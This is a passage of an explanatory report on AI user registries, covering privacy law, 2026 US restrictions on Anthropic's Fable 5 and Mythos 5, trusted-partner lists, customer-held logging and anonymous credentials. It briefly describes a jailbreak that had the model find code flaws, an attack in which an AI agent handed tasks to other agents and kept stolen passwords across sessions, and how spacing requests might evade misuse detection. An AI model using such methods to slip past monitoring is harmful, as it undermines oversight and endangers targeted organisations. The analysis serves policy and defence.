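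The company that keeps a registry also has rights. Los Angeles required hotels to record their guests' names and addresses and to show the register to any police officer who asked. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court left the record-keeping requirement in place but struck down the inspections on demand, because a hotelkeeper who refused risked arrest before a neutral party had reviewed the request. An American law that let police inspect an AI company's registry on demand would probably fail for the same reason.

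### What European law asks before anyone collects a name

American courts mostly consider what happens when the government wants to see a record, whereas European Union rules apply from the moment an organisation collects it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, requires a legal ground for holding personal data, such as a contract or a legal duty. An organisation must also state why it wants the data and must not reuse the data for an incompatible purpose (purpose limitation). It may collect only what the stated purpose requires (data minimisation), and it must delete the data once it no longer needs it.

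An AI company may be able to recognise people it has banned by document number alone. If so, it would have trouble justifying a permanent copy of the whole passport. Face templates need a stronger justification, because the GDPR treats biometric data used to identify somebody as a special category, like health data.

The company must also tell users how long it will keep their data, or how it will decide. European regulators say in their guidance that a general promise to keep data for as long as necessary is not enough. A company that told its European users only that it keeps data as long as "reasonably necessary", the phrase in Anthropic's consumer policy, would struggle to show that it complied.

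Purpose limitation wouldn't necessarily prevent a government from later using registry data for a new purpose, as Singapore's did with its Covid-19 data. The GDPR allows a new law to authorise a new use if the law is necessary and proportionate for an aim such as fighting crime. A European court reviewing an AI registry would therefore focus mainly on proportionality.

### European rulings on records of everyone

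The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has worked out what proportionality means in a long series of cases about phone and internet records. A 2006 EU law made telecoms companies store data on who contacted whom, when and from where, for six months to two years. It did not cover the content of calls and messages. The Court struck the law down in *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014).

The judges accepted that the data could help fight serious crime, even though criminals could use other means of communication. By the same reasoning, the existence of open-weight models probably wouldn't be enough on its own to make a court strike down an AI registry. The judges objected to the law's breadth. It affected practically the whole European population, including people with no link to crime, and it set no adequate limits on which officials could see the data. It also didn't require a court or another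 independent body to approve access beforehand.

Later rulings distinguish between kinds of data. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the Court confirmed that governments may not make companies store everybody's traffic and location data to fight crime, though they may require this for a limited time if there is a serious threat to national security. Governments may require companies to keep all customers' names and addresses, even to fight ordinary crime, because this information reveals little about anyone's private life. In 2024 the Court let a French agency match internet addresses to names to pursue illegal copying, on condition that companies keep the different kinds of data strictly separate so that officials cannot combine them into a picture of someone's life.

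The European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU court, has accepted mandatory SIM registration, which is still closer to a registry of AI users. In *Breyer v. Germany* (2020), two Germans complained about having to register their prepaid SIM cards. The court found by six votes to one that the requirement was a fairly limited intrusion and did not violate their right to privacy, even though nobody has demonstrated that SIM registration reduces crime.

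AI activity logs would be much harder to justify legally than records of names. Prompts are content, which even the 2006 law left out. In its first *Schrems* ruling (2015), the Court of Justice held that giving authorities general access to the content of communications damages the core of the right to privacy, which no public interest can justify. These cases concerned telecoms companies and messages between people, and a court might put chatbots in a different legal category. But it's hard to see why it would consider conversations with them less private.

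### Who may read a register of owners?

The law can also limit who may see a register that is itself lawful. To fight money laundering, the EU required member states to keep registers of companies' real owners. From 2018 it also required them to let any member of the public see the owners' names, nationalities, countries of residence, and months and years of birth. After a Luxembourg company and a person on the register challenged this, the Court of Justice struck down public access in November 2022. It reasoned that anyone could look people up out of curiosity, and could copy and pass on what they found. Officials could still use the registers, and the Court accepted that journalists and groups fighting money laundering had a legitimate interest in seeing them.

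A European registry of AI developers could therefore make public that a model has an entry, as McKernon and colleagues propose, and show the owners' personal details only to officials and people with a good reason to ask. A public list of individual users would almost certainly be unlawful. The ruling protects companies less, since a company's name is usually not personal data.

### The proportionality test applied to AI

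The test comes from Article 52 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. A limit on a right must have a basis in law, leave the core of the right intact and serve a recognised aim. It must also help achieve that aim, go no further than strictly necessary, and do more good than harm. The table applies this test to two registries that a government might require by law, one covering 20,000 vetted users of a cyber model and the other covering 50 million users of an ordinary chatbot. These figures are invented and come from the earlier trawling example.

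| Question | Names and purposes of 20,000 vetted users | Names and prompts of 50 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Does the core of the right to privacy survive? | Yes | No, if officials can search the prompts freely |
| Is there a recognised aim? | Yes, preventing serious crime | Yes, the same one |
| Can the registry help? | Yes | Yes, even if some offenders avoid it |
| Would something less intrusive do? | Perhaps, if the company could delete the documents after checking them | Yes, a registry for the riskiest capabilities |
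| Is the benefit worth the intrusion? | Probably, because members applied for extra access and can leave | Probably not, because 99,999 of every 100,000 people listed are not offenders |

Even the narrow registry would need clear rules on who can see it and when the company deletes entries. It would also be harder to defend if people had to join it to keep their jobs, because they would have less choice about applying.

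The difficult case is a registry of all 50 million users that contains only names and account numbers. An American court might well see it as a much larger version of *Lamont*, since everyone would have to identify themselves before asking a lawful question. European judges have been more willing to accept lists of names, and a government could argue that registering a chatbot account is no worse than registering a SIM card.

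That argument is incomplete because a name in the registry can lead to what the person wrote to the AI. A phone company normally doesn't keep recordings of its customers' calls, but an AI company may keep its users' conversations for years. Whether such a registry is lawful in Europe could therefore depend less on the list of names than on how soon the company deletes the prompts.

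## Who decides who is on the list, and who gains from that power?

Until June 2026, American AI companies decided for themselves who could use their most sensitive models. Since then the US government has taken part in the choice, without publishing its criteria. Officials can use this power to protect hospitals and electricity companies by giving them the best models first, or to reward friends. An organisation they leave out has hardly any way to object.

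### A voluntary scheme, then a compulsory letter

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It directed officials to set up classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers would give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to anyone else, and would help officials select the "trusted partners" who get it early. The order gives secure innovation and the protection of critical infrastructure as the purposes of early access, but sets no criteria for choosing among applicants. It also states that it doesn't authorise a mandatory licence.

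Ten days later, on 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used a different law to order Anthropic not to give Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence. Anthropic had released Fable 5 on 9 June. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the two are the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards for the general public and Mythos went only to a limited group. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and didn't explain why the restriction was necessary.

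The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the restriction covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't separate users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone and kept its other models available.

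The dispute was about a "jailbreak", a way of getting a model past its safeguards. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a method that essentially meant asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix the flaws. The company reviewed a demonstration and found only a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. It conceded that probably no developer can prevent every jailbreak, but argued that new releases would stop across the industry if the government applied the same standard to everyone.

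Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee. According to S&P Global (2026), a representative asked him about a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House about the models' safeguards. Kessler wouldn't confirm or deny the report, but said the letter was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk, not a phone call. He added that such letters, unlike licence applications, don't need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. Outsiders would need to see the evaluation to judge who was right, and Lutnick's letter didn't include it.

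Many security professionals sided with Anthropic. Two days after the order, more than a hundred cyber and technology executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked the administration to lift it. In an open letter quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026), they argued that the ban had taken the best models away from defenders "without any real risk to justify it". Some of their companies presumably wanted the models back, but the executives were also well placed to know what defenders had lost. Josh Kamdjou, a security executive, also opposed restricting Mythos for now, but thought later models might be dangerous enough to justify limits.

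### A hundred organisations get Mythos back

On 26 June Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the letter let more than 100 American institutions use Mythos 5, including large companies and government agencies. An annex named them. The exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own.

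Lutnick wrote that his department had considered "diversion risks", the chance that a model ends up with someone who shouldn't have it, and that appropriate safeguards were now in place. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that Anthropic had also committed to work with the government on standards and releases, but that the letter gave no details of that commitment.

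The more dangerous version therefore came back first, while the version with extra safeguards stayed off. Officials could vet 100 organisations, but not the hundreds of millions of people Anthropic had offered Fable to.

On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 customers. It had planned a general launch, but the government asked it to start with a small group and received the participants' names. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reported that OpenAI hadn't publicly named the customers. OpenAI said it didn't want this kind of process to become "the long-term default".

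Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both Anthropic models on 30 June, ending what *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cybersecurity News, 2026) calls an 18-day standoff. By 8 July the administration had also approved a broad launch of GPT-5.6.

### Did the Commerce Department have the power to do this?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two provisions he cited. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the government require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including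 China and Russia.

The law firm Mayer Brown thinks that public reports of the models' hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for this worry. But the letter required a licence for every foreigner, whether a Canadian lawyer or a Russian intelligence officer, which the firm calls unprecedented.

A more basic objection is that using a model may not be an export. If an engineer in California shows controlled source code to a visiting French colleague, American law treats this as an export to France (a "deemed export"). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a Fable user differs from the French colleague because the user only sends prompts and gets answers, and never sees the model's weights or source code. Mayer Brown adds that the Commerce Department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software isn't an export. Congress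 is considering a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests its sponsors think current law doesn't cover it.

The department could reply that access gives away the technology indirectly, since a competitor can train a copy on a model's answers. The Harvard essay compares this to ordinary software. Customers usually receive a program in a form that only machines can easily read, but a skilled programmer can reconstruct the source code from it with a lot of work. The regulations still don't treat giving someone the program in that form as a deemed export.

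No court has settled the question. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5, asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to the model and argued that the government had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act. Legion had lost access because some of its developers worked from Canada, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*.

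In Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), Legion's lawyer said the case was about whether an agency can shut off a commercial service "without warning, without evidence, and without process". Legion dropped the case once access returned, so the government could send another such letter at any time. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary route in the June executive order.

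### Who has chosen the trusted partners since July?

In July the government launched Gold Eagle, which the White House (2026) describes as a clearinghouse for receiving and patching software vulnerabilities. Anonymous sources told CNBC that the White House would also use Gold Eagle to approve which companies could use new models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Its approval would extend to partners in OpenAI's Daybreak and in Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic had first shared Mythos. A White House official denied this and said that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies".

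Both accounts could be accurate. A company may formally make the decision while knowing that it may receive a letter like the one Anthropic received if it ignores the government's wishes. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, takes this view in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, arguing that the June order works as a threat to every developer and makes the scheme "voluntary" in name only.

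Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that it exempts cheaper open models from the review. But the administration declined to publish the text, which was still secret in October.

The known criteria are therefore very general. Officials want to protect critical infrastructure and prevent diversion. Semafor reported that they had worried about Mythos partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company. A medium-sized water company cannot learn from this whether it qualifies, where to apply or how long to wait. In September The Information suggested that membership might be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America", while also reporting confusion about the programme.

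On 3 December officials met six companies that had signed a voluntary safety accord with the White House. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the deadlines they agreed for hiring external auditors and putting internal controls in place, but it lists nothing about how officials choose trusted partners.

### How Britain's testers lost access and got it back

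The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models before their release, and Anthropic credits it with helping to test Fable 5's safeguards. In September the White House decided that American officials should review new models first. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the explanation "because they're American companies".

The administration told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold models from the institute until American officials considered them secure, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit. Anthropic also didn't share the latest version of Mythos with the institute and didn't explain why.

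The exclusion soon ended. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026) relayed the newspaper's report on 12 October, and Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed it the same day. The Telegraph attributed the change to Narayan's lobbying, and he partly credited a recent summit with King Charles. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

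The institute is one of the most experienced testers in the world, and it still needed help from ministers and a king to regain its access. A university laboratory in Brazil would not have that kind of help.

### Would better records have prevented the June shutdown?

Desai, who sells identity checks, is partly right to blame the shutdown on poor user records. With reliable records of nationality, Anthropic could have kept the models running for Americans.

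Records would have helped less than this suggests, though, because the order itself was so broad. Suppose a model has 100 million users, of whom 25 million are American and 10,000 work for hostile intelligence services. (These numbers are invented.)

| | Users who lose access | Of these, users who don't work for a hostile service |
|---|---|---|
| No records, so the company cuts off everyone | 100,000,000 | 99,990,000 |
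| Verified nationality, and the order covers all foreigners | 75,000,000 | 74,990,000 |
| The company can identify the 10,000 accounts, and the order covers only them | 10,000 | 0 |

Recording nationality would have spared a quarter of the users, but it would have meant asking all 100 million for it, including Americans. Even that might not have been enough. Greenberg Traurig warns that companies may have to control access through internal tools and AI agents that pass requests to a model, and the AI company may not know who is using those tools and agents. The last row of the table would require good intelligence about particular accounts, which a passport scan doesn't provide.

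The most useful record in June was much simpler. It was a short list of vetted organisations, named in the second letter. The letter exempted all their staff, including foreign staff, so nobody there had to sort colleagues by nationality. The list was enough to restore those organisations' access to Mythos.

Better records could also make restrictions more common. The June shutdown hurt large American companies, whose executives complained within two days, and the government gave way within three weeks. If only foreigners had lost access, most of the people affected would have had no vote in the United States and fewer contacts in Washington. The order might well have lasted longer, and officials might have been quicker to issue the next one.

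### Could the government favour its friends?

According to the Center for American Progress, the current arrangement would let the administration secretly decide that the Republican National Committee is a trusted partner and the Democratic National Committee isn't, which would give one party better AI tools before an election. The administration could also hold back one company's model while allowing a competitor's, perhaps from a company in which the president's family has invested.

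The Center for American Progress doesn't claim that either has happened. It accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. But the Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February and was trying to designate it a "supply chain risk". Without published reasons, outsiders can't tell whether the June order was about security or part of that dispute.

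To find out whether a list is fair, an auditor needs to know who applied as well as who got in. Suppose 200 security firms apply, and the owners of 50 have donated to the governing party. If officials admit 40 of those 50 but only 45 of the other 150, the acceptance rates are 80% and 30%. The gap might have an innocent explanation, such as the donors owning larger firms with better security. The auditor could test that explanation by comparing the applications with the criteria, but neither is public.

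Some of the criticism comes from the president's own side. David Sacks, his former chief AI adviser, warned in June that the country would depart from its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). Dean Ball, another former adviser, objected that the government had cut off foreign customers "arbitrarily and abruptly". Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) reports his view that the decision undermined an official programme to sell American AI abroad. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, complained that appointees were choosing companies one by one with no law or oversight.

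AI companies wouldn't be neutral if they made the choice. Before June, Anthropic and OpenAI often gave early access to major business customers, and a company may be reluctant to help a competitor. But an applicant rejected by the government may lose access to both companies' models, whereas one rejected only by Anthropic can still try OpenAI.

The AI companies depend on the government's goodwill too. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that each company negotiates alone and that one in Anthropic's position has little leverage to refuse a government request. A shared standard for access would make refusal easier, because a company could point to a rule that also bound its competitors. RUSI also thinks that closeness to the government can help a company win public contracts, so some companies may not want to refuse.

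### Why do small firms pay more?

Greenberg Traurig says a customer under an order like the one in June might have to find every internal tool that can reach the restricted model, work out which users are foreign nationals, block or redirect their requests, and keep records to prove it. The customer would have to pay for most of this work before any employee used the model.

Suppose the legal advice and software changes cost $200,000 a year for a firm of any size, and checking each employee costs another $50. The firms in the table all earn $200,000 per employee, so they differ only in size.

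| Employees | Revenue | Cost of compliance | Cost per employee | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $4 million | $201,000 | $10,050 | 5% |
| 2,000 | $400 million | $300,000 | $150 | 0.075% |
| 100,000 | $20 billion | $5.2 million | $52 | 0.026% |

The prices are invented and probably exaggerate the difference, since a firm with 20 employees has fewer tools to check than a bank. Specialist contractors could also spread the cost of the software over many customers. But even if the smallest firm could comply for $40,000, that would be 1% of its revenue, almost 40 times the share that the largest firm spends. Many small firms would probably switch from the restricted model to an older or open-weight one.

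Firms also have to persuade whoever keeps the list. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, told Bloomberg Government that companies would end up "competing for political favors" instead of for customers. Large companies already have lobbyists in Washington, while a startup would have to hire one without knowing what officials want to hear.

### How much is early access worth?

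The first GPT-5.6 customers were the only ones with access to the model for at least 12 days, from 26 June to 8 July. If OpenAI released a new model every three months and gave its partners the same head start, they would be the only customers with the newest model about 13% of the time (12 of 91 days). With a six-week head start, the figure would be 46%.

A hospital on the list would use this time to repair its systems, which is the purpose of the scheme. A security firm on the list also gets a commercial advantage. It can offer clients a test with a model its competitors can't use, and some of those clients may stay after the competitors get access. It can also advertise that it is on the list, which clients may take as a sign of quality even if officials chose the firm for other reasons.

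This makes a place on the list valuable, and more so as the list gets shorter. Existing partners therefore have a reason to argue for strict admission and long delays, and they can usually cite security as the justification.

Countries can be left off the list too. RUSI expects American restrictions to push other governments to build their own models or adopt open-weight ones, many of which are Chinese. Singapore's national AI programme already builds on a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. If other governments turned to these alternatives, American AI companies would lose customers.

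### Who has trouble getting on any list?

Foreign employees were the most obvious losers in June. Camille Stewart Gloster, who worked on cyber policy in the Biden White House, told Bloomberg Government that security companies depend on staff from around the world. She warned that a blunt restriction could split teams, slow the repair of flaws and push people into workarounds that are harder to see. A foreign engineer might, for example, ask an American colleague to enter her prompts, so that her requests would appear under the colleague's name.

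The second June letter solved this problem only at listed organisations. A foreign engineer at a bank in the annex could use Mythos 5, but she would have lost access if she moved to an unlisted startup. If a future order again depends on nationality, a small firm may prefer to hire citizens to avoid applying for a licence.

Independent researchers face a different obstacle, because these lists mostly consist of organisations. Someone who looks for flaws in free software in their spare time has no compliance department and no client to provide a reference. The AI companies' own programmes are slightly more open to such researchers at their lower tiers. Researchers who test the AI models themselves may be even worse off. RUSI notes that there is no agreed definition of adequate access for outside evaluators, and a critical evaluator may hesitate to publish if the company or government it criticises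 can revoke its access.

People without identity documents can't pass an ordinary identity check, as refugees have found with SIM cards. A rule based on nationality would create another problem for stateless people. American export regulations treat a deemed export as going to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, and some stateless people have neither. An AI company that faced penalties for guessing wrongly would probably refuse them access.

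### What safeguards do critics want?

RUSI asks who sets the levels of access, "on what published criteria, and with what recourse" for those denied access. Most of the proposed safeguards address one of these questions.

The first step would be to publish the criteria, because rejected applicants can't show that officials made a mistake without knowing the rules. Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could add an entry to its public export control list, in a category for newly controlled technologies, and state which technical abilities make a model subject to control. The same rule would then apply to every developer. The criteria for partners could also be public, such as running critical infrastructure and having certain security measures. Officials could reasonably object that a foreign intelligence service would set up a company to meet these criteria, so they could publish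 the basic requirements but keep some background checks secret.

Giving reasons matters more when an organisation loses access it already had. Lutnick's first letter named no specific problem for Anthropic to correct, so the company had to guess what was wrong from conversations with officials. Some evidence will be classified, but officials can usually say whether they are worried about a model's safeguards, a customer's owners or a particular employee.

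An appeal should go to someone who didn't make the original decision, and it has to be fast. If partners get a model 12 days before everyone else, an appeal that takes 30 days comes too late to help a firm that should have been on the list.

Judicial review is hard to obtain. The June executive order states that it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, so a rejected company can't sue for breach of it. Congress has also exempted export control decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for challenging a federal agency. In 2022 a federal appeals court held that a Chinese textile company couldn't use that Act to contest its place on an export blacklist. The company could argue only that the Commerce Department had clearly exceeded its powers, and it lost. Legion made a similar argument against the June order, but the government withdrew the order a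 week after Legion sued.

The Center for American Progress wants a new law that would give the president a temporary power to restrict a dangerous model, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the decision. Anthropic has asked for something similar. It accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, as long as a statute sets out a transparent process based on technical facts.

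Europe already has part of such a law. RUSI points out that the EU's AI Act gives officials published powers to demand documents from developers and evaluate their models. Those powers cover the government's own access, but not which hospital or security firm should get a model first.

A time limit may be the most practical of these safeguards. Neither a court nor Congress is likely to act within 18 days, but if an order expired after, say, 14 days, officials would have to justify renewing it while the evidence was still fresh. The list of partners could have a time limit too. If everyone else automatically got access after a fixed number of days unless officials published a reason for delay, being left off the list because of a mistake or a grudge would do much less harm.

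## Can a registry serve investigators without exposing everyone?

A registry can largely avoid exposing everyone if investigators only want to trace accounts they already have reason to suspect. Its keeper can list fewer people, divide the records between several bodies, or use cryptography to hide each name until a court orders it revealed. Each measure takes something away from investigators, most often the ability to search by name or to link one person's accounts at different companies.

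### Listing fewer people

If an AI company registers only people who want its riskiest capabilities, everyone else could still ask about drug side effects without showing a passport, and they would have no registry record for anyone to steal or misuse. In the earlier example, the registry would include the 20,000 vetted users and leave out the 50 million ordinary ones.

If a registry covers only people with access to restricted capabilities, investigators have no verified name for anyone who does harm with the ordinary model. Brandt's fraud needed only persuasive text messages, so she would never have applied for a restricted capability. A narrow registry suits harms that depend on such a capability, such as finding new flaws in a power company's software. The AI company should still review the registry's scope regularly. Once an open-weight model offers the same capability, the AI company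 could stop registering people for access and delete the old entries.

The company can also register organisations instead of individuals. It would then hold a security firm's business details but not the passports of its 75 testers. Police who wanted to know which tester sent a request would have to ask the firm, which works well unless the firm is a front.

A compromise is to give each tester a numbered account and let their employer keep the list of names. The AI company's log would show that tester 12 sent a request, and police could ask the employer who that was. Independent researchers would still need to register as individuals, since they have no employer to keep the list.

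### Who should hold the records?

With one central store, an investigator could find all of a suspect's AI accounts by searching for their name. But an official could just as easily list everyone who uses a particular model, and a thief could steal all the records in a single break-in.

If each AI company keeps its own records, as American gun dealers do, searching everyone's records at once is much harder. But police must then know which company to ask, or ask all of them.

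One body could also hold the identity records and another the activity logs, much as Persona and Anthropic do now. Police would need both bodies to cooperate, which takes longer, and the AI company couldn't use names to spot one person running several suspicious accounts. Anthropic's staff can still view the identity documents on Persona's platform, so a stricter version would require outside approval each time they did.

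Even when a model's developer can't see usage logs, the company holding them may know which customers they came from. Some customers use Claude through Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Amazon keeps traffic from two of Anthropic's models for up to 30 days, may have its own staff review what its software flags, and doesn't share the data with Anthropic. This protects customers from curious staff at Anthropic, but Amazon also bills these customers, so it knows who they are as well as what they asked.

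### Anthropic leaves the logs with its customers

Anthropic went further in September 2026, when it temporarily relaxed its 30-day retention rule for business customers who had objected. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, it promised eligible customers zero data retention on two models until a new system was ready. An early version of that system opened on 23 November.

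Customers still have to keep their prompts and outputs for 30 days, but can now do so in their own cloud storage, as Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, reported. With all its privacy options switched on, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works roughly like this:

1. An employee uses Claude. The prompts and outputs go to storage that the employer controls, and Anthropic deletes its temporary copies.
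2. The employer encrypts the stored conversations with its own keys and decides which of its staff may read them.
3. Software scans the conversations together, looking for misuse that no single request would reveal.
4. If the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case" with the type of harm and the reference numbers of the conversations, but none of their text.
5. The employer's security team reads the conversations and reports back to Anthropic.

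Anthropic also gets an alert, but can't open the conversations. Abdullahi, in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, gives the employer seven days to respond.

Step 3 targets attacks spread over many requests. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) mentions such an attack on about 50 organisations, in which an AI agent handed tasks to other agents and kept stolen passwords and keys from one session to the next.

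The system is well suited to detecting stolen accounts. If a thief uses a bank's secret key, each request may look ordinary, but the bank's staff, who also want to catch the thief, can compare the flagged conversations with what their colleagues were doing.

This system is much less suitable when the customer is the offender. If Northgate Leads had used it, the Safety Case would have gone to the company itself, and Brandt could have reviewed her own fraud. She would also have held the encryption keys, so she might have destroyed the evidence before the police arrived. Anthropic could presumably have closed the account if it found her reply unconvincing, but it couldn't have shown the police the messages. Anthropic limits the system to eligible organisations, which may keep out small, unknown firms like hers.

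Police would also find it harder to trace a crime to an account. The made-up reference number from the fraud case would be in one customer's storage, where Anthropic's staff couldn't search for it. Anthropic could perhaps have its scanning software search for a number and report only the matching account, but it hasn't announced such a feature.

The design has other gaps. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) notes that Anthropic hasn't disclosed how long a period the software examines at once, so outsiders can't tell how far apart an attacker would have to space requests to avoid detection. Anthropic also hasn't explained why it needs 30 days rather than 10 or 60. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists features the arrangement doesn't cover, including uploaded files and code that Claude runs on Anthropic's computers.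 It also says Anthropic may keep flagged conversations for up to two years, even for customers with zero data retention, but doesn't say whether this applies to the new system.

More than 100 customers helped design it, including a quarter of the 100 largest American companies, but ordinary Claude users still don't get this choice.

The Stack reported that OpenAI had introduced a policy similar to Anthropic's in August. According to Metz, OpenAI is also testing a method that would hide prompts from its staff even while the model processes them. If it works, OpenAI would have no readable conversations to hand over.

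### Who may look, and who checks them?

Whoever holds the records, somebody has to decide when investigators may see them.

| Rule | Harm it reduces | What investigators give up |
|---|---|---|
| A court order for each lookup | Officials browsing out of curiosity, or to find critics | Speed, and lookups based on a hunch |
| A log of every lookup | Misuse that nobody notices | Some secrecy, because a leaked log would show whom police suspect |
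| An independent auditor | Lookups with false or missing reasons | Staff time |
| Fixed deletion dates | Theft and later reuse of old records | Names in cases that surface late |
| Penalties for misuse | Officials leaking or selling records | Little, though some officials may become too cautious |

A court order protects bystanders only if it covers something specific, such as one account or one session, rather than everyone who asked about a poison. Emergencies also need an exception. If someone's life is in danger, the company could answer at once and the police could justify the request to a judge within, say, 48 hours.

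An auditor doesn't have to read every request. Suppose officials make 2,000 lookups a year, 20 of them improper, and the auditor examines 100 at random. Each improper lookup has a 5% chance of being in the sample, so the chance of catching at least one is about:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

With 300 lookups, the chance rises to about 96%. But the auditor will recognise an improper lookup only if officials had to record a reason and case number at the time, in a log they can't edit afterwards.

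Deletion dates matter most for people who have stopped using the service. If 200,000 registered users leave each year and the company keeps their files for five years, it will eventually hold files on a million former users, compared with 200,000 if it keeps them for one year. The company can also delete some records sooner than others, for example the passport image after a week, the activity log after 30 days and the name a year after the account closes.

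Deleting records on a schedule hinders investigators less than it might seem, because police can ask the company to preserve one suspicious account's records before the deletion date. The company then keeps those records until a judge decides whether the police may see them, and deletes everyone else's on schedule. This doesn't help if nobody notices the crime before the records are deleted.

### How can a company ban someone without knowing their name?

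These rules all depend on people following them. With cryptography, a company can avoid holding readable names in the first place.

An anonymous credential is a cryptographic proof that its holder meets a condition, such as having passed an identity check, without showing who the holder is. Researchers have worked on such credentials since the 1980s. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposed using them to distinguish real people from AI systems online. Its two basic requirements are that an issuer gives each person at most one credential and that nobody can link that person's activity on different services, even if the issuer and the services share their records.

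The credential lets a company ban someone but doesn't reveal the person's name, even to a court. The protocol below adds the name in encrypted form for investigators.

Suppose Marta Lind wants to use restricted models from two invented AI companies, Birch and Maple. She first shows her passport to an issuer, such as a government ID office, which checks that she hasn't enrolled before. Her phone picks a secret random number, *s*, about 77 digits long, and sends it to the issuer in the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope. The issuer signs the envelope together with her name and an expiry date, using a digital signature that anyone can check but only the issuer can produce. This signed package is her credential. The issuer knows she has a credential but never sees *s*.

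When she signs up with Birch, her phone calculates a pseudonym:

N = H(*s*, Birch)

H is a hash function, which turns any input into a number of fixed length. The same input always gives the same output, but a small change to the input gives a completely different one. Nobody can feasibly work backwards from the output to the input. Marta's pseudonym might be 7f3a at Birch and c912 at Maple (real pseudonyms are much longer), so the two companies won't find a match if they compare their lists.

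The secret has to be random. If Marta's phone used a nine-digit passport number instead, there would be only a billion possibilities. An ordinary computer could try them all within minutes and find the one that gives 7f3a. For the same reason, a company that stores hashes of its users' passport numbers hasn't made those users anonymous.

Birch also needs to know that Marta didn't invent her pseudonym, but showing her credential would reveal her name. Her phone instead sends a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose you want to convince a colour-blind friend that a red ball and a green ball have different colours. Your friend holds them behind their back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them to you again. You say whether they were swapped. If the balls were identical, you could only guess, and the chance of guessing correctly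 20 times in a row is less than one in a million. After 20 correct answers, your friend is convinced that the balls differ but still doesn't know which one is red.

Marta's phone uses mathematics instead of balls to prove three things to Birch:

- The issuer signed her credential, and it hasn't expired.
- Her pseudonym comes from the secret in that credential and the name "Birch".
- An encrypted file attached to her application contains the name in that credential.

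Birch can't read the encrypted file. Her phone adds fresh random numbers each time it encrypts her name, so the file she gives Maple differs from the one she gave Birch. Otherwise the companies could link her accounts by comparing files.

If Marta breaks the rules, Birch bans 7f3a. She can get a new email address and payment card, but her phone will calculate 7f3a again when she reapplies. Birch can recognise her without keeping her passport number or a template of her face.

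The issuer must also stop her from getting a new secret by claiming to have lost her phone. It could issue a replacement only after the old credential expires, but people who really had lost their phones would have to wait too.

### Opening one name
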